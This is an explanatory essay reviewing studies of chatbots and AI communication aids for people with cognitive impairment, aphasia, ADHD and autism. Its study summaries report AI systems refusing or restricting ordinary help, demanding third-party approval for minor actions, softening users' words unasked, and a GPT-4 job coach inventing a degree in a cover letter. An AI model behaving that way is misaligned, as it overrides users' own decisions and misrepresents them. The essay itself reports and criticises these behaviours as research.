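Developers can make a chatbot safer for people with cognitive impairment by limiting what it says or by involving someone else. For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 older adults with mild or moderate cognitive impairment about using such systems. They also spoke to 14 doctors and relatives about patients they could not interview. The participants used apps for health questions, memory training, health management and companionship. Some apps relied heavily on language models, and others combined them with fixed rules. The researchers identified five mechanisms that shaped how people used these apps.

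The first, called "AI capability constraint", restricts what the system may say or how certain it may sound. When one man asked whether his dizziness was serious, the app told him that there were many possible causes and he should contact a doctor, and he trusted it more for that. Another man complained that he always got this advice, even when he only wanted "a general idea". The restriction protects people from a confident wrong diagnosis, but it also leaves them less able to handle minor matters themselves.

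"Human oversight embedding" requires another person to check or approve a decision. When a 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required face recognition from a second person. This check could stop someone from accidentally disabling a medication reminder, but it also meant he couldn't adjust his own schedule. The man who had welcomed the cautious answer about his dizziness objected strongly to needing his family's approval, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

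"Cognitive engagement maintenance" keeps people thinking for themselves by giving them questions and hints before an answer. When a man couldn't find his medicine, the app asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. Meng and colleagues regard this as the only mechanism that directly supports a person's own judgment, while the other four are mainly protective. It can guard against overreliance on the app, but people can't choose to get an easy answer. The man said the questions kept coming when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use the app.

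Under "human–AI relationship regulation", the app limits long chats or directs the user to another activity. One man joked that his chatbot would "push me away". A doctor approved of the limits because he or she feared that AI would weaken already fragile relationships, though the study doesn't show that this happens. Another man sometimes wanted to keep talking to the chatbot because it was more convenient than talking to people. The limit may protect him from isolation, but it also lets a developer decide how an adult spends his time.

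The last mechanism, "risk transparency and control", covers warnings, recording notices and privacy settings. These can give users more control, but only if users understand them. One man said that a recording notice made him uneasy because he didn't know what it meant. A woman stopped what she was doing when she got a warning to contact her family, although she didn't fully understand why. Another woman's son chose her settings, which may have protected her data from strangers but left him in control instead of her.

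How people experience these restrictions can depend on the stage of their illness. One woman with mild impairment said that the accessibility features were "big barriers", because tasks she used to complete alone now took many steps and involved other people. Almost all the participants with mild impairment described similar conflicts. A man with moderate impairment said that he would once have been angry about getting so little information, but that the limited amount was now "just right for me".

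Caregivers described few such conflicts among people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the apps suited these patients, who used them less, expected less of them, and often had someone else press the buttons. One caregiver said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." Complaints were also hard to find because the researchers removed or qualified caregivers' statements about what patients felt. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a patient's unhappiness could enter the data only if it showed in their behavior.

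The evidence for the restrictions' drawbacks is stronger than the evidence for their benefits, because users described the drawbacks from experience but the study didn't measure whether any of the five mechanisms prevented harm. The headings in the interview guide also resembled the five mechanisms. The researchers say they did not use the guide to code the answers, but it may still have influenced what people talked about.

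Meng and colleagues propose adjusting the protection to each person, for example by relaxing oversight for someone who regularly makes sound low-stakes decisions. They also want users to be able to say which decisions they can handle alone. This is more promising than setting the rules by diagnosis, since changing the time of a reminder is much less risky than changing a drug dose. But they suggest that software could estimate how well someone is coping from signs such as slow replies. Software that does this could underestimate people with aphasia or brain injury, who may know exactly what they want but need ten seconds to find a word.

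### Asking for a person

Some people with aphasia want more human involvement in automated systems, as long as they can decide when it happens. In *Computer Says No*, Curtis, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) worked with 42 people, 29 with aphasia, to examine how British welfare services treat disabled applicants. Participants ranked services with picture cards, mapped where they had got stuck, and watched five short fictional videos about automated welfare. Their complaints about existing services come from experience, but their views on AI are hopes and fears about imagined systems.

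They described passwords, two-factor logins and smartphone-only portals that people who can't read or write fluently found unusable. Some had learned to time their phone calls to the second to get ahead in the queue. People with invisible disabilities felt they had to perform their disabilities to be believed, and found the forms and phone assessments humiliating. One person's appeal was still two years away. Getting help depended heavily on having a relative or advocate who could deal with the system.

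Participants wanted patience above all from future AI services. Advokit, a toolkit that grew out of the project, lists slow turn-taking, a choice of speaking, typing or using pictures, and room for a trusted supporter. It also includes a clear route to a named person, which participants compared to a Radar key, the key that disabled people in Britain use to open locked accessible toilets. Disabled people choose when to use a Radar key, whereas in the apps that Meng's participants used, the software determined when to bring in somebody else.

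Participants also wanted systems that explain their decisions and tell people what they are entitled to. They worried that officials would blame AI for cuts to benefits, but they did not oppose the technology itself. Curtis has since worked with people with aphasia on features for Advokit that use a language model to help produce stories about claiming benefits.

### The people who are missing

These studies include very few first-hand accounts from people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues classified 11 of their 45 patients as severely impaired, and all 11 were among the patients whose caregivers spoke for them. Kladouchou and colleagues excluded people whose aphasia was so severe that they might not understand the study or be able to consent. Hu and colleagues accepted people with severe injuries, but only if they were their own legal guardians, had a smartphone and home internet,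 and correctly answered five questions about the study.

These rules protect people from research they haven't agreed to, but they also exclude many who would have the most trouble with a chatbot. The difficulties in these studies are therefore probably milder than those of disabled people in general. Caregivers can only partly speak for the people excluded. In Meng's study, caregivers tended to value control and predictability, while the patients who could speak for themselves cared more about making their own decisions.

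People who have given up on the technology are also missing from these studies. Most participants in the Google study searched several times a day, and six of the nine people with brain injury had used a voice assistant before. Curtis and colleagues recruited through a charity in London, so they were less likely to reach people with no support. None of these studies would easily have found someone who tried a chatbot once, couldn't get through the reply and never opened it again.

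## Do chatbots push ADHD and autistic users to sound like everyone else?

Many autistic people and people with ADHD write about chatbots online, so researchers can study what they tell one another as well as what they say in interviews. A few complain that chatbots assume everyone thinks like a neurotypical person, but many more ask a chatbot to make their own words sound conventional. Most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT and OpenAI's GPT-4 models from 2023 and 2024, and much more of it is about autism than ADHD.

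### What they use chatbots for

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, collected posts and comments that mentioned AI or chatbots from 61 Reddit communities for neurodivergent people between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and January 2024. They kept 27 communities, for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, because only those had enough material. They read 1,653 entries and identified 20 uses of chatbots.

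Autistic users wrote most often about dealing with other people. They asked ChatGPT why someone had behaved as they did, practiced difficult conversations, and had it adjust the tone of their emails. Users with ADHD wrote mostly about work, asking it to break a large task into steps or summarize a long document. The table shows how often some of these subjects came up, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

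| Subject | Share of autism entries | Share of ADHD entries |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating with other people | 34.7% | 6.7% |
| Getting the tone right (part of the row above) | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| Emotional well-being | 28.3% | 7.3% |
| Work and productivity | 7.7% | 26.3% |
| Complaint that replies are too neurotypical | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Complaint that the text lacks the user's own voice | 3.3% | 1.7% |

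Complaints about neurotypical assumptions in replies appeared in only about five entries in each group. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes the problem as frequent and notes that users work around it by stating their neurotype in the system prompt. These counts don't support that description, but they may understate the problem because people may not notice a neurotypical assumption or bother to post about it.

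One user with ADHD complained that ChatGPT's replies didn't follow their way of thinking, so getting something useful took many rounds of prompting. An autistic user found a popular prompt that makes ChatGPT act as a life coach and keep asking detailed questions. The questions made the user's mind go blank, so the user wrote and shared a different version of the prompt. Asking for clarification can prevent the misunderstandings described in earlier sections, but a series of questions was an obstacle for this user.

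Tools designed for people with ADHD may have little to do with tone. *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether 2.0, an assistant that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It records which windows are open and how long the computer has been idle, then gives the model a summary so that users don't have to explain where they left off. One mode asks about the project and writes a checklist, and others help with coding, debugging and review.

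Shah and colleagues report that Tether 2.0 helped with dividing up tasks and resuming work after interruptions. However, they had trouble recruiting software engineers with ADHD, and only one used the tool. The experts who assessed it watched a video instead. The study is better evidence of what its designers think engineers with ADHD need than of how well the tool works.

### Masking with and through a chatbot

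Masking means suppressing or disguising neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical. An autistic person might force eye contact, for example, or add pleasantries to an email that was already complete. According to *Chasing Shadows* (2026), people mask in response to social pressure they can rarely refuse, and masking often harms their mental and physical health. But it may help someone who consciously chooses it for a particular situation, for instance to stay safe.

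A chatbot can give people a break from masking, because they don't need to disguise themselves from it. It can also help them mask with other people, by disguising how they normally write. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in posts by autistic people on Reddit, X and Tumblr. They collected 6,013 posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used a language model to filter out irrelevant posts, which left 3,984, and a researcher then excluded posts about other people's experiences.

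Some users experienced something close to the opposite of pressure to be neurotypical. One person found it refreshing that the AI wouldn't take offense at a reply that was "too matter-of-factly" worded. Another, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words asking for help and got it. Some felt ChatGPT resembled them, and one called it "the first place that thinks in a way we do."

Others used ChatGPT to write to colleagues. One person wanted to tell a colleague that they had contacted him three times in a week and received only a vague "later" while their users were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm message saying that the writer's part of the system was working and that the colleague needed to take the lead on a fix. The extract Ma and colleagues print doesn't mention the three earlier messages or the angry users. If the full email left them out too, it was more polite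 but gave the colleague less reason to hurry.

Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026), in *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults in the United States, most of whom had ADHD or were autistic. Twelve described AI as a tool for masking. One saw a flaw in this, because chatbot text can itself sound robotic. Participants also worried that AI would reinforce the stereotype that autistic people communicate like robots. The sample was mostly young and comfortable with technology and included nobody who avoided AI, so the proportion who see AI as a masking tool could be quite different among neurodivergent people in general.

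In most of these accounts, the person already wanted to sound more neurotypical, usually because of how others had reacted in the past. The chatbot may add to that pressure over time, though it didn't create it. One person whose posts Ma and colleagues read used ChatGPT more and more because it got good results, until they couldn't send an email without it. They felt that algorithms were dealing with people through them, and called this the "ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues suggest that each success persuaded such users that their natural voice was inadequate. That is plausible, but the study does not report how common this experience was.

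### What counts as tone policing

Tone policing usually means criticizing how someone says something instead of addressing what they said. For chatbots it helps to separate three behaviors. Suppose an autistic accountant has drafted a message to a colleague, "Your figures are wrong. Send me the right ones by 3." In this invented example, she asks a chatbot for help in three different ways:

- **Unrequested softening:** She asks it to check her spelling. It returns "Hi Tom, hope you're well! I noticed a couple of small things in the figures", which changes her tone and also makes the errors sound minor.
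- **Misreading directness:** She asks what could have caused the errors. It tells her that she sounds upset and suggests taking a break before she writes to Tom.
- **Advice to conform:** She asks how to get accurate figures in future. It advises her to smile more and chat with Tom about his weekend.

If she had asked for a friendlier version of the message, the chatbot should have softened it, but still kept the deadline in and made clear that the figures were wrong.

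### Softening without a request

None of the studies discussed here measured how often chatbots soften a message unasked. The nearest evidence comes from job applications. *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* (Hall, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined a chatbot on Mentra, an employment platform for neurodivergent people. The chatbot used GPT-4, had instructions to act as a job coach, and had access to each user's work history, interests and diagnosis. The researchers analyzed 348 conversations with 271 users, 60% of whom were autistic, and interviewed 15 neurodivergent people.

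The chatbot described applicants with phrases such as "quick learner" and "thrives in fast-paced environments". Participants found this language alienating and false because it described the kind of workplace they tried to avoid. In one cover letter, the chatbot invented a degree in graphic design.

The stock phrases are weaker evidence of neurotypical bias than they appear, because they are common in cover letters no matter who writes them, and a neurotypical applicant might have received the same ones. But the effect on a neurodivergent applicant could be worse. They could get an interview with a letter about enjoying constant pressure, then end up in a job they can't stay in.

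When users sent vague or emotional messages, the chatbot tended to give generic advice instead of asking what they meant. People who understood the technology could often get better results with explicit instructions. Many others didn't feel confident enough to correct it, and some took its mistakes as evidence of their own shortcomings. Some people with brain injury also blamed themselves when Alexa misunderstood them. Self-blame is particularly harmful with cover letters, because applicants may conclude that they ought to be the conventional person the chatbot has described.

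Carik and colleagues also found that some people edited ChatGPT's drafts to restore their own voice. Most seem to have considered the drafts useful starting points, so their complaint was more about the extra work than about being silenced. It is unclear how much they had asked ChatGPT to change.

### Directness read as rudeness

The most detailed evidence on how a model judges direct speech comes from Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*. They had GPT-4o write 300 two-line dialogues in which the second speaker is direct or takes words literally, as many autistic people do. An autistic co-author and two autistic advisers then corrected the dialogues. The set has 100 examples of each of three situations:

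- **A literal answer to an indirect request:** The first speaker asks, "Did you check if there are any tickets left?" and the second replies, "Yes, I checked."
- **A literal reading of a figure of speech:** The first says that a man's words "cut like a knife", and the second asks whether anyone is bleeding.
- **A blunt remark:** The first is thinking of taking up photography. The second replies, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up."

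The researchers then gave each dialogue back to GPT-4o and asked it, "as a communication expert", whether the first speaker, the second, both or neither needed to improve. They repeated the question after adding a statement that one speaker was autistic, an instruction to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", or both. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked only the direct speaker.

| Situation | No added context | One speaker is autistic | Neurodiversity-informed stance | Both additions |
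|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal answer to an indirect request | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Literal reading of a figure of speech | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Blunt remark | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

GPT-4o almost never picked the other speaker or both. In the ticket example, the person asking could have avoided the problem by saying "How many tickets are left?" GPT-4o generally treated the hint as normal and the literal answer as the fault, calling such answers "vague" and "unhelpful" even when it granted they were correct. This reflects an assumption Milton objects to, that when two people misunderstand each other, the autistic one has made the mistake.

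When the second speaker took a figure of speech literally, GPT-4o sometimes described the reply as sarcastic, dismissive, or a deliberate attempt to dodge the subject. At other times it interpreted the misunderstanding as a clever joke and faulted neither speaker. Both interpretations left out the possibility that the person might have meant exactly what they said.

The results for blunt remarks are harder to interpret because a remark like "Don't get your hopes up" is discouraging as well as direct, and many autistic people would consider it unkind. GPT-4o accepted a flat refusal to go to the beach from someone who disliked sand and the sea, but objected when a speaker told a would-be chess player that most people lose interest fast. This suggests it was reacting partly to discouragement, not only to plain wording. The study also didn't collect neurotypical people's judgments of the same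 dialogues, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was harsher than they would have been.

Even with a prompt indicating that one speaker was autistic, GPT-4o sometimes recommended that the direct speaker say more in case the other person was the autistic one, so this information could count against the person it was meant to help.

In a second experiment, Haroon and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 arguments between partners, choose one partner to be autistic, and revise the conversation. GPT-4o praised the autistic partners' logic, but showed them missing the emotional point, struggling to express their feelings and apologizing. In one case it suggested that autism might explain why a partner had broken a laptop. The instructions encouraged stereotypes by requiring GPT-4o to make one partner recognizably autistic, but didn't specify which stereotypes to use.

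Both experiments concern conversations between two other people. A chatbot could find fault with a blunt remark in a transcript and still answer a blunt user without comment. Some users' experience suggests this happens. One autistic person in Carik's study was greatly relieved that ChatGPT didn't misunderstand their direct questions, and Ma and colleagues found similar comments. Haroon's results apply more directly when someone pastes in an argument with a partner and asks who was at fault. They would also matter if an employer used a model to score job interviews, as Haroon and colleagues warn.

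A model can also refuse to discuss a subject or give a standard warning. An autistic Reddit user complained that when they discussed autism negatively, ChatGPT sometimes told them this was inappropriate and reminded them how varied the spectrum is. The user suspected the restriction was wise but still found it frustrating. *On Speakers' Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots* (2025) tested four open models with neurodivergent user personas, and safety mechanisms caused some of the models to deny service.

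Those refusals show that a safety measure can get in the way of neurodivergent users, but not that blunt wording caused the problem. None of these studies tested how crisis responses or rules on abusive language handle disinhibited speech after a brain injury or the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette syndrome.

### Advice to fit in

The best evidence that a chatbot advises users to conform comes from a study in which most participants liked the chatbot. For *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 autistic adults who had problems communicating at work. All of them struggled with unclear instructions, and colleagues judged them for asking for more detail. One said asking made her look as if she needed "hand-holding" when she only needed a better description of the task. Five felt they had nobody to turn to for help.

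Each participant had two conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and two with a graduate student posing as a chatbot. In conversations of up to ten minutes, participants asked about their own difficulties at work. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 5.75 for helpfulness and 6.05 for how well it understood them, compared with 4.2 and 4.75 for the student.

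Participants liked GPT-4's numbered steps, quick answers and friendly tone, and being able to ask in private. Several of these qualities have little to do with whether the advice was good. The student often asked follow-up questions, which seven participants found off-putting. GPT-4 tended to assume missing details and answer at once, which made four participants less sure its advice applied to them. The student had three years of work experience and had consulted a job coach beforehand, so the comparison doesn't show that participants would have preferred GPT-4 to the coach.

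Jang and colleagues then asked a counselor who coaches neurodivergent job-seekers to review the conversations. She thought much of GPT-4's advice matched what she would have said. But some of it depended on social knowledge that the person might not have. For example, GPT-4 recommended being "approachable". A neurotypical reader might take this to mean making eye contact, laughing at jokes and having relaxed body language, but an autistic reader might not know what it meant, or might find eye contact hard. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) reports that when one participant asked how to make friends, the chatbot suggested simply walking up to people and talking to them.

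The researchers noticed that GPT-4 often recommended masking, such as by smiling, keeping eye contact and joining large group discussions. Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic, and it then gave such advice less often but didn't stop. The researchers may have contributed to this by instructing GPT-4 to use a "workplace appropriate style".

However, the counselor also objected when GPT-4 told someone to embrace their "unique qualities". In her experience, many autistic people get into trouble at work when they do that. She also worried that GPT-4 wrote as if difficult meetings would go well. Someone might follow its script for requesting an accommodation and not know what to do if the supervisor refused. She wanted practical advice that explained the risks, not only less pressure to conform. Her views are informed by experience, but she is one person and reviewed the conversations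 in a single session.

### Who should do the adapting?

According to Jang and colleagues, developers can't avoid taking sides. A model trained to meet the counselor's standards would often help people satisfy an employer's expectations. The participants wanted something that would explain neurotypical rules without judging them for not knowing the rules. Some disability scholars would go further and have the model challenge the expectations themselves.

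There are good reasons to help people who want to sound more conventional. Someone who could lose a job over a curt email can't wait for the office to become more tolerant, and having a chatbot add the pleasantries may be less tiring than thinking them up. In the Reddit communities Carik studied, a user with ADHD said that checking replies with ChatGPT had often saved them from embarrassment. Refusing to soften these users' messages for the sake of authenticity would override their wishes just as much as softening everything.

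The objection is that such help leaves all the adapting to the neurodivergent person. If chatbots soften every blunt email, colleagues never have to learn that bluntness needn't mean hostility. For a similar reason, two of Jang's participants were reluctant to rely on GPT-4. They wanted to be sure their own voice came through in a conflict.

A chatbot could respect both positions by keeping the user's wording unless they ask for a change. If a message might offend, it could say so once, offer a softer version beside the original and point out any change in meaning. It could also interpret other people's messages for the user. One autistic Reddit user had already built a version of ChatGPT that rewrites an employer's vague instructions in plain language and makes any hidden meaning explicit.

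*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to train neurotypical people. It simulates a conversation with Julia, a character who is direct and takes words literally. The user types a message, and the system offers three versions of it, for example one that asks a question plainly and two that only hint at it. If the user sends a hint, Julia asks what they mean. The system then explains how she understood the message, which version would have been clearer and why. In another scenario, Julia says something blunt, and the user can either complain about her tone or accept that she meant no harm.

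NeuroBridge uses the same version of GPT-4o that usually blamed the direct speaker in the dialogue experiment. With suitable instructions and advice from autistic people, the model could explain the direct speaker's point of view instead. Blaming the direct speaker is therefore a default that developers can change, at least for a narrow task like this one.

After trying the system, all twelve neurotypical participants, aged 18 to 34, described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others". Most found the feedback constructive, though it sometimes felt like instruction and made them defensive. Most also considered Julia a realistic portrayal of an autistic person, but Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues warn that people who know little about autism might accept an inaccurate portrayal just as readily. The study relied on surveys and interviews, so we don't know whether participants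 later treated a blunt colleague any differently.

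## When a model helps someone speak, whose words are they?

An autistic person who asks ChatGPT to soften an email usually has a draft to compare with the result. Someone who can produce only two or three words has no draft, and when a model expands those words into a sentence, the model supplies most of it. AAC tools, which supplement or replace speech, increasingly work this way. Older devices offer a fixed set of words, pictures and stored phrases, while newer ones can write a sentence for the situation.

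Much of the research on these tools concerns people who have trouble speaking or typing but no difficulty with language itself, such as people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles. They can usually tell right away whether a suggested sentence expresses what they mean, but someone with aphasia may not be able to.

### From three words to a spoken sentence

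Suppose a woman with aphasia wants to tell a neighbor that her sister fell, went to the hospital by ambulance, and is home again. The table follows this example through a typical tool.

| Step | Effort saved | How the meaning can change |
|---|---|---|
| She enters "sister", "fall" and "hospital". | She needs only three words and no grammar. | Nothing shows that her sister is home again. |
| The model offers "My sister fell and is in the hospital", "My sister had a fall, so I took her to the hospital" and "My sister is going to the hospital this fall". | She doesn't have to build a sentence. | The model has guessed how the words fit together, and all three guesses are wrong. |
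| She picks the second sentence. | One tap replaces a lot of typing. | She accepts a false detail because the other options are worse. |
| A synthetic voice says it. | She doesn't have to pronounce anything. | The neighbor hears a fluent, definite statement with no sign of guesswork. |

She could start again and add "ambulance" and "home", but the neighbor is waiting and the mistake may seem too small to fix. If she had picked the first sentence, the neighbor might have gone to the hospital to visit.

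In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a similar tool they built for people with aphasia. The user presses a button to show whether they want to make a request, ask a question or state a fact, then enters two to four keywords. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, writes three simple sentences, which the user can listen to before choosing one.

The buttons rule out some wrong guesses, but they can't supply a missing word. One woman who wanted to ask about buying a theater ticket entered "employee, date, theater". The tool suggested asking whether the employee was scheduled to work at the theater that day. That question fits her keywords well, but without "ticket", the model had little chance of guessing what she wanted.

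### What people with aphasia thought of the help

Eleven people with aphasia took part in Mao's study, and eight of them tried the sentence tool and three other prototypes. One of the three drew a picture of what the user had said so the user could check it. Another corrected written sentences, and the last turned a conversation about a past event into a diary entry.

Participants' experiences of conversation without such tools help explain the appeal. One woman said people turned to her husband for answers, although she could speak if they waited. A man said that after several failed attempts he would give up or agree with the other person, even if that wasn't what he meant. Other people were already substituting their words for his, so a tool that sometimes gets his meaning wrong could still represent him better.

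The sentence tool delighted a man who usually answered in single words. "Great sentences for words, man," he said. Another man described a visit to Notre Dame University in fragments about a statue of Mary, candles and praying. The diary tool turned these into a summary that described the visit as a "spiritual experience" and "memorable". He had only called it nice, but he liked the result and felt it had organized what he was "messing up". The tool had added some of the words, but he had the chance to read and approve them.

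Other summaries would have misled a listener. When a man said he went to London "for to eat", the tool took this as "for Eid" and wrote about celebrating the Muslim festival. He noticed the error and rejected the summary. A woman typed a misspelled message to thank her friend Michelle for treating her to dinner, but the corrected version thanked Michelle "at the diner last night".

The picture tool exposed one such mistake before it did any harm. When a woman said "Sunday", the tool showed her an ice cream sundae. She was pleased, because she would not otherwise have realized that someone could misunderstand her. Pictures are also a useful check for people who find reading hard, but this tool's pictures were not always accurate. When she asked for brunch at a restaurant, it drew a picnic in a meadow.

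Mao and colleagues warn that as models improve and their errors become subtler, users may trust text that doesn't say what they meant. They also think some of the praise may have been too generous, because the researchers operated the prototypes for participants over Zoom.

Aphasia-GPT is a web app that takes speech from a person with aphasia and suggests well-formed sentences. Bailey, Herget and colleagues (2024) tested it with three people who had moderate aphasia and concluded, in *Generative AI Applied to AAC for Aphasia*, that it might best suit people with non-fluent aphasia who make few sound errors. Someone whose words come out distorted needs more help but gives the app less intelligible speech to use.

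Such differences are a reason to let people choose which parts of the job a model does. In *Do-It-Yourself AAC*, Lee and Valencia (2026) gave people with aphasia physical puzzle blocks that stood for functions such as taking a picture, suggesting a sentence or reading text aloud, and that could be joined to describe a tool. Eight people with mild to moderate aphasia took part, and all five who attended the workshop designed at least one tool. Most participants found the functions for completing and correcting sentences useful, but they disagreed sharply about the ones that used images. The study shows that people with aphasia can design such tools, but the tools existed only as plans, so it didn't test how well they would work in conversation.

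### What speed is worth

*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that people speak at over 150 words a minute, while someone using a text-based AAC device may produce as few as two. At that speed, a ten-word sentence takes five minutes, by which time the conversation will probably have moved on.

*The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of language models for this problem. Twelve AAC users tried suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but wanted them to match their own style. In one example, the other person asks how things are going and the user types "OK". The suggested replies include "I'm doing well, thanks", which is more cheerful than "OK" and could keep a friend from asking what is wrong.

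Language models can save considerable time for people who type with their eyes. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) tested SpeakFaster, which expands heavily abbreviated text into full phrases. Two people with ALS wrote 29 to 60% faster with it than with their usual kind of keyboard. But suggestions take time to read. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) cites earlier work by Kristensson and Müllners showing that predicted words can speed up or slow down a typist, depending on how and when they appear. People with aphasia who read slowly could lose much of the benefit.

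Users may sometimes care more about timing than wording. The five AAC users in *Why So Serious?* (2024) were willing to give up some control over their words to make a joke before the conversation moved on.

### A model trained on one man's conversations

If users want suggestions that sound like them, an obvious solution is to train the model on what they have said before. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who lost his speech as a teenager, communicates by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. He tried this approach on himself, and *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in an autoethnography, a study of the researcher's own experience.

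Weinberg first recorded his side of every face-to-face conversation for seven months, a total of 19,764 messages. The team removed messages he didn't want to disclose, and a filter removed another 269 for offensive language. They split the remaining messages after each word and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to predict the rest, such as "are you?" after "hello, how". Weinberg then used the model for three months in 2025. It suggested how to finish each message as he typed, and he could accept the whole suggestion or only the first few words.

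He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, and most often took a single word. His typing speed averaged 41.7 words a minute in messages where he used a suggestion and 31.4 in the others. That difference is weak evidence that the model made him faster, because his speed varied widely. The suggestions also worked best when he was explaining familiar subjects, such as his research, and he may have typed faster on those anyway. He was already a quick typist for an AAC user, so slower users might have more to gain.

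The suggestions fitted well in some conversations. When a colleague asked what a knish was, the model described it as "basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes", which was accurate and sounded like him. It also switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he does. It was nearly useless when he helped a friend fix some code, and he accepted only two of its 740 suggestions. At an airport, where he was late and needed short, practical sentences, he rejected all 130.

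Even before the model existed, he changed what he said because he knew the app was saving his words. He avoided swearing, gossip and dark jokes, and once went back to an ordinary notes app to complain about a neighbor. The filter then removed more of the same kind of language. This was partly deliberate, since he didn't trust a model to judge when a crude joke was appropriate. But a model trained on his most careful conversations could only imitate a more polite version of him.

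Once the model was running, he noticed that its suggestions steered conversations toward familiar subjects and phrases. In one academic discussion, he accepted a suggested ending he hadn't planned, about analyzing themes in people's responses, because it was accurate and useful. At other times, the suggestions mentioned his religion or details of his family history that he had mentioned only once or twice. He could reject these suggestions, but people reading his screen could already see them and sometimes mistook them for his own words. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

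Weinberg could spot an unwanted suggestion immediately and type something else. On average, he rated his control over how the app represented him at 3.94 out of 5. Weinberg and colleagues caution that their conclusions assume a literate user without cognitive impairment who can review suggestions. A person with aphasia who needs the model for most sentences would have fewer chances to correct it, and the model would have fewer of that person's own sentences to learn from.

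### When the voice belongs to a company

Listeners also learn who is speaking from the sound of a voice. For *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries and interviewed six about their synthetic voices. Most respondents found their current voice adequate for communicating, but a majority said it was hard to personalize. Non-binary and transgender respondents, and those born outside the United States, gave lower ratings for how well the voice matched their identity.

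When Weinberg first used a speaking device in Argentina, its Spanish voices had Mexican or Castilian accents. More than ten years later he created an Argentine voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, and felt represented by a device for the first time since losing his speech. Then the company updated its model, and his voice began to change accent mid-sentence. He had not chosen the change, which affected the voice he used for presentations and public speaking.

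The survey did not ask about diagnoses, and the study covers only adults without intellectual disabilities. People who have never spoken have no earlier voice to match, unlike those who lost their speech and may remember how they used to sound.

### Does the help weaken the skill?

Lee and Valencia's participants disagreed about whether AI should serve as an alternative voice. One welcomed the idea, while another feared it would slow rehabilitation. Clinicians raised a similar concern about *Understood*, an aid for adults with ADHD built by Zhang, Li and Li (2025). It runs on the HoloLens 2, a headset that displays text over the wearer's view of the room, and uses GPT-4o to summarize the conversation, suggest a few words when the wearer gets stuck and signal when they have gone off topic.

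Ten adults with ADHD (average age 21) each had two conversations of about seven minutes with a researcher, one with the headset and one without. The researchers gave them extra information to remember and encouraged them to develop several ideas before summing up.

| Average per conversation | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pauses | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| Length of each pause | 6.2 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
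| Times off topic | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Length of each spell off topic | 49.1 seconds | 34.3 seconds |

Only the differences in length were statistically significant, so the aid seems to have helped people recover when they got stuck or drifted, but there is no good evidence that they got stuck or drifted less often. Multiplying the averages suggests that total pause time fell from nearly two minutes to just over one.

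A suggestion could help someone recall a memory of their own. One participant couldn't think of a favorite place until the aid suggested "City Park", which reminded them of a picnic there a few years earlier. Another already had a word in mind but couldn't get it out, and unrelated suggestions made this harder. So the same feature could help someone who can't think of what to say but hinder someone searching for a particular word, which is the usual problem in anomia.

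Some participants used the suggestions often. One of the two clinicians who reviewed the recordings warned that these participants might stop thinking for themselves and lose communication skills. The other worried that the aid treated only surface symptoms. The designers had tried to discourage overuse by placing the controls outside the wearer's direct line of sight, making suggestions disappear after a while and showing how often the wearer had asked for help.

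A single short session can't show whether anyone's skills declined. Decline is a greater concern for a person who is recovering language after a stroke and needs practice than for someone whose difficulty is unlikely to change. Even during recovery, a person could practice with a therapist and still use the aid at the pharmacy.

### Do the sentences start to sound alike?

*AI helps stroke survivors find their voice* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, quotes a message that one client wrote with ChatGPT's help. In it, he recommends ChatGPT for "crafting thoughtful replies to comments" and improving communication skills. A researcher at the university hopes such tools will let people with aphasia express their identity. The message may say exactly what the client wanted to say, but it is generic enough that many other ChatGPT users could have sent it.

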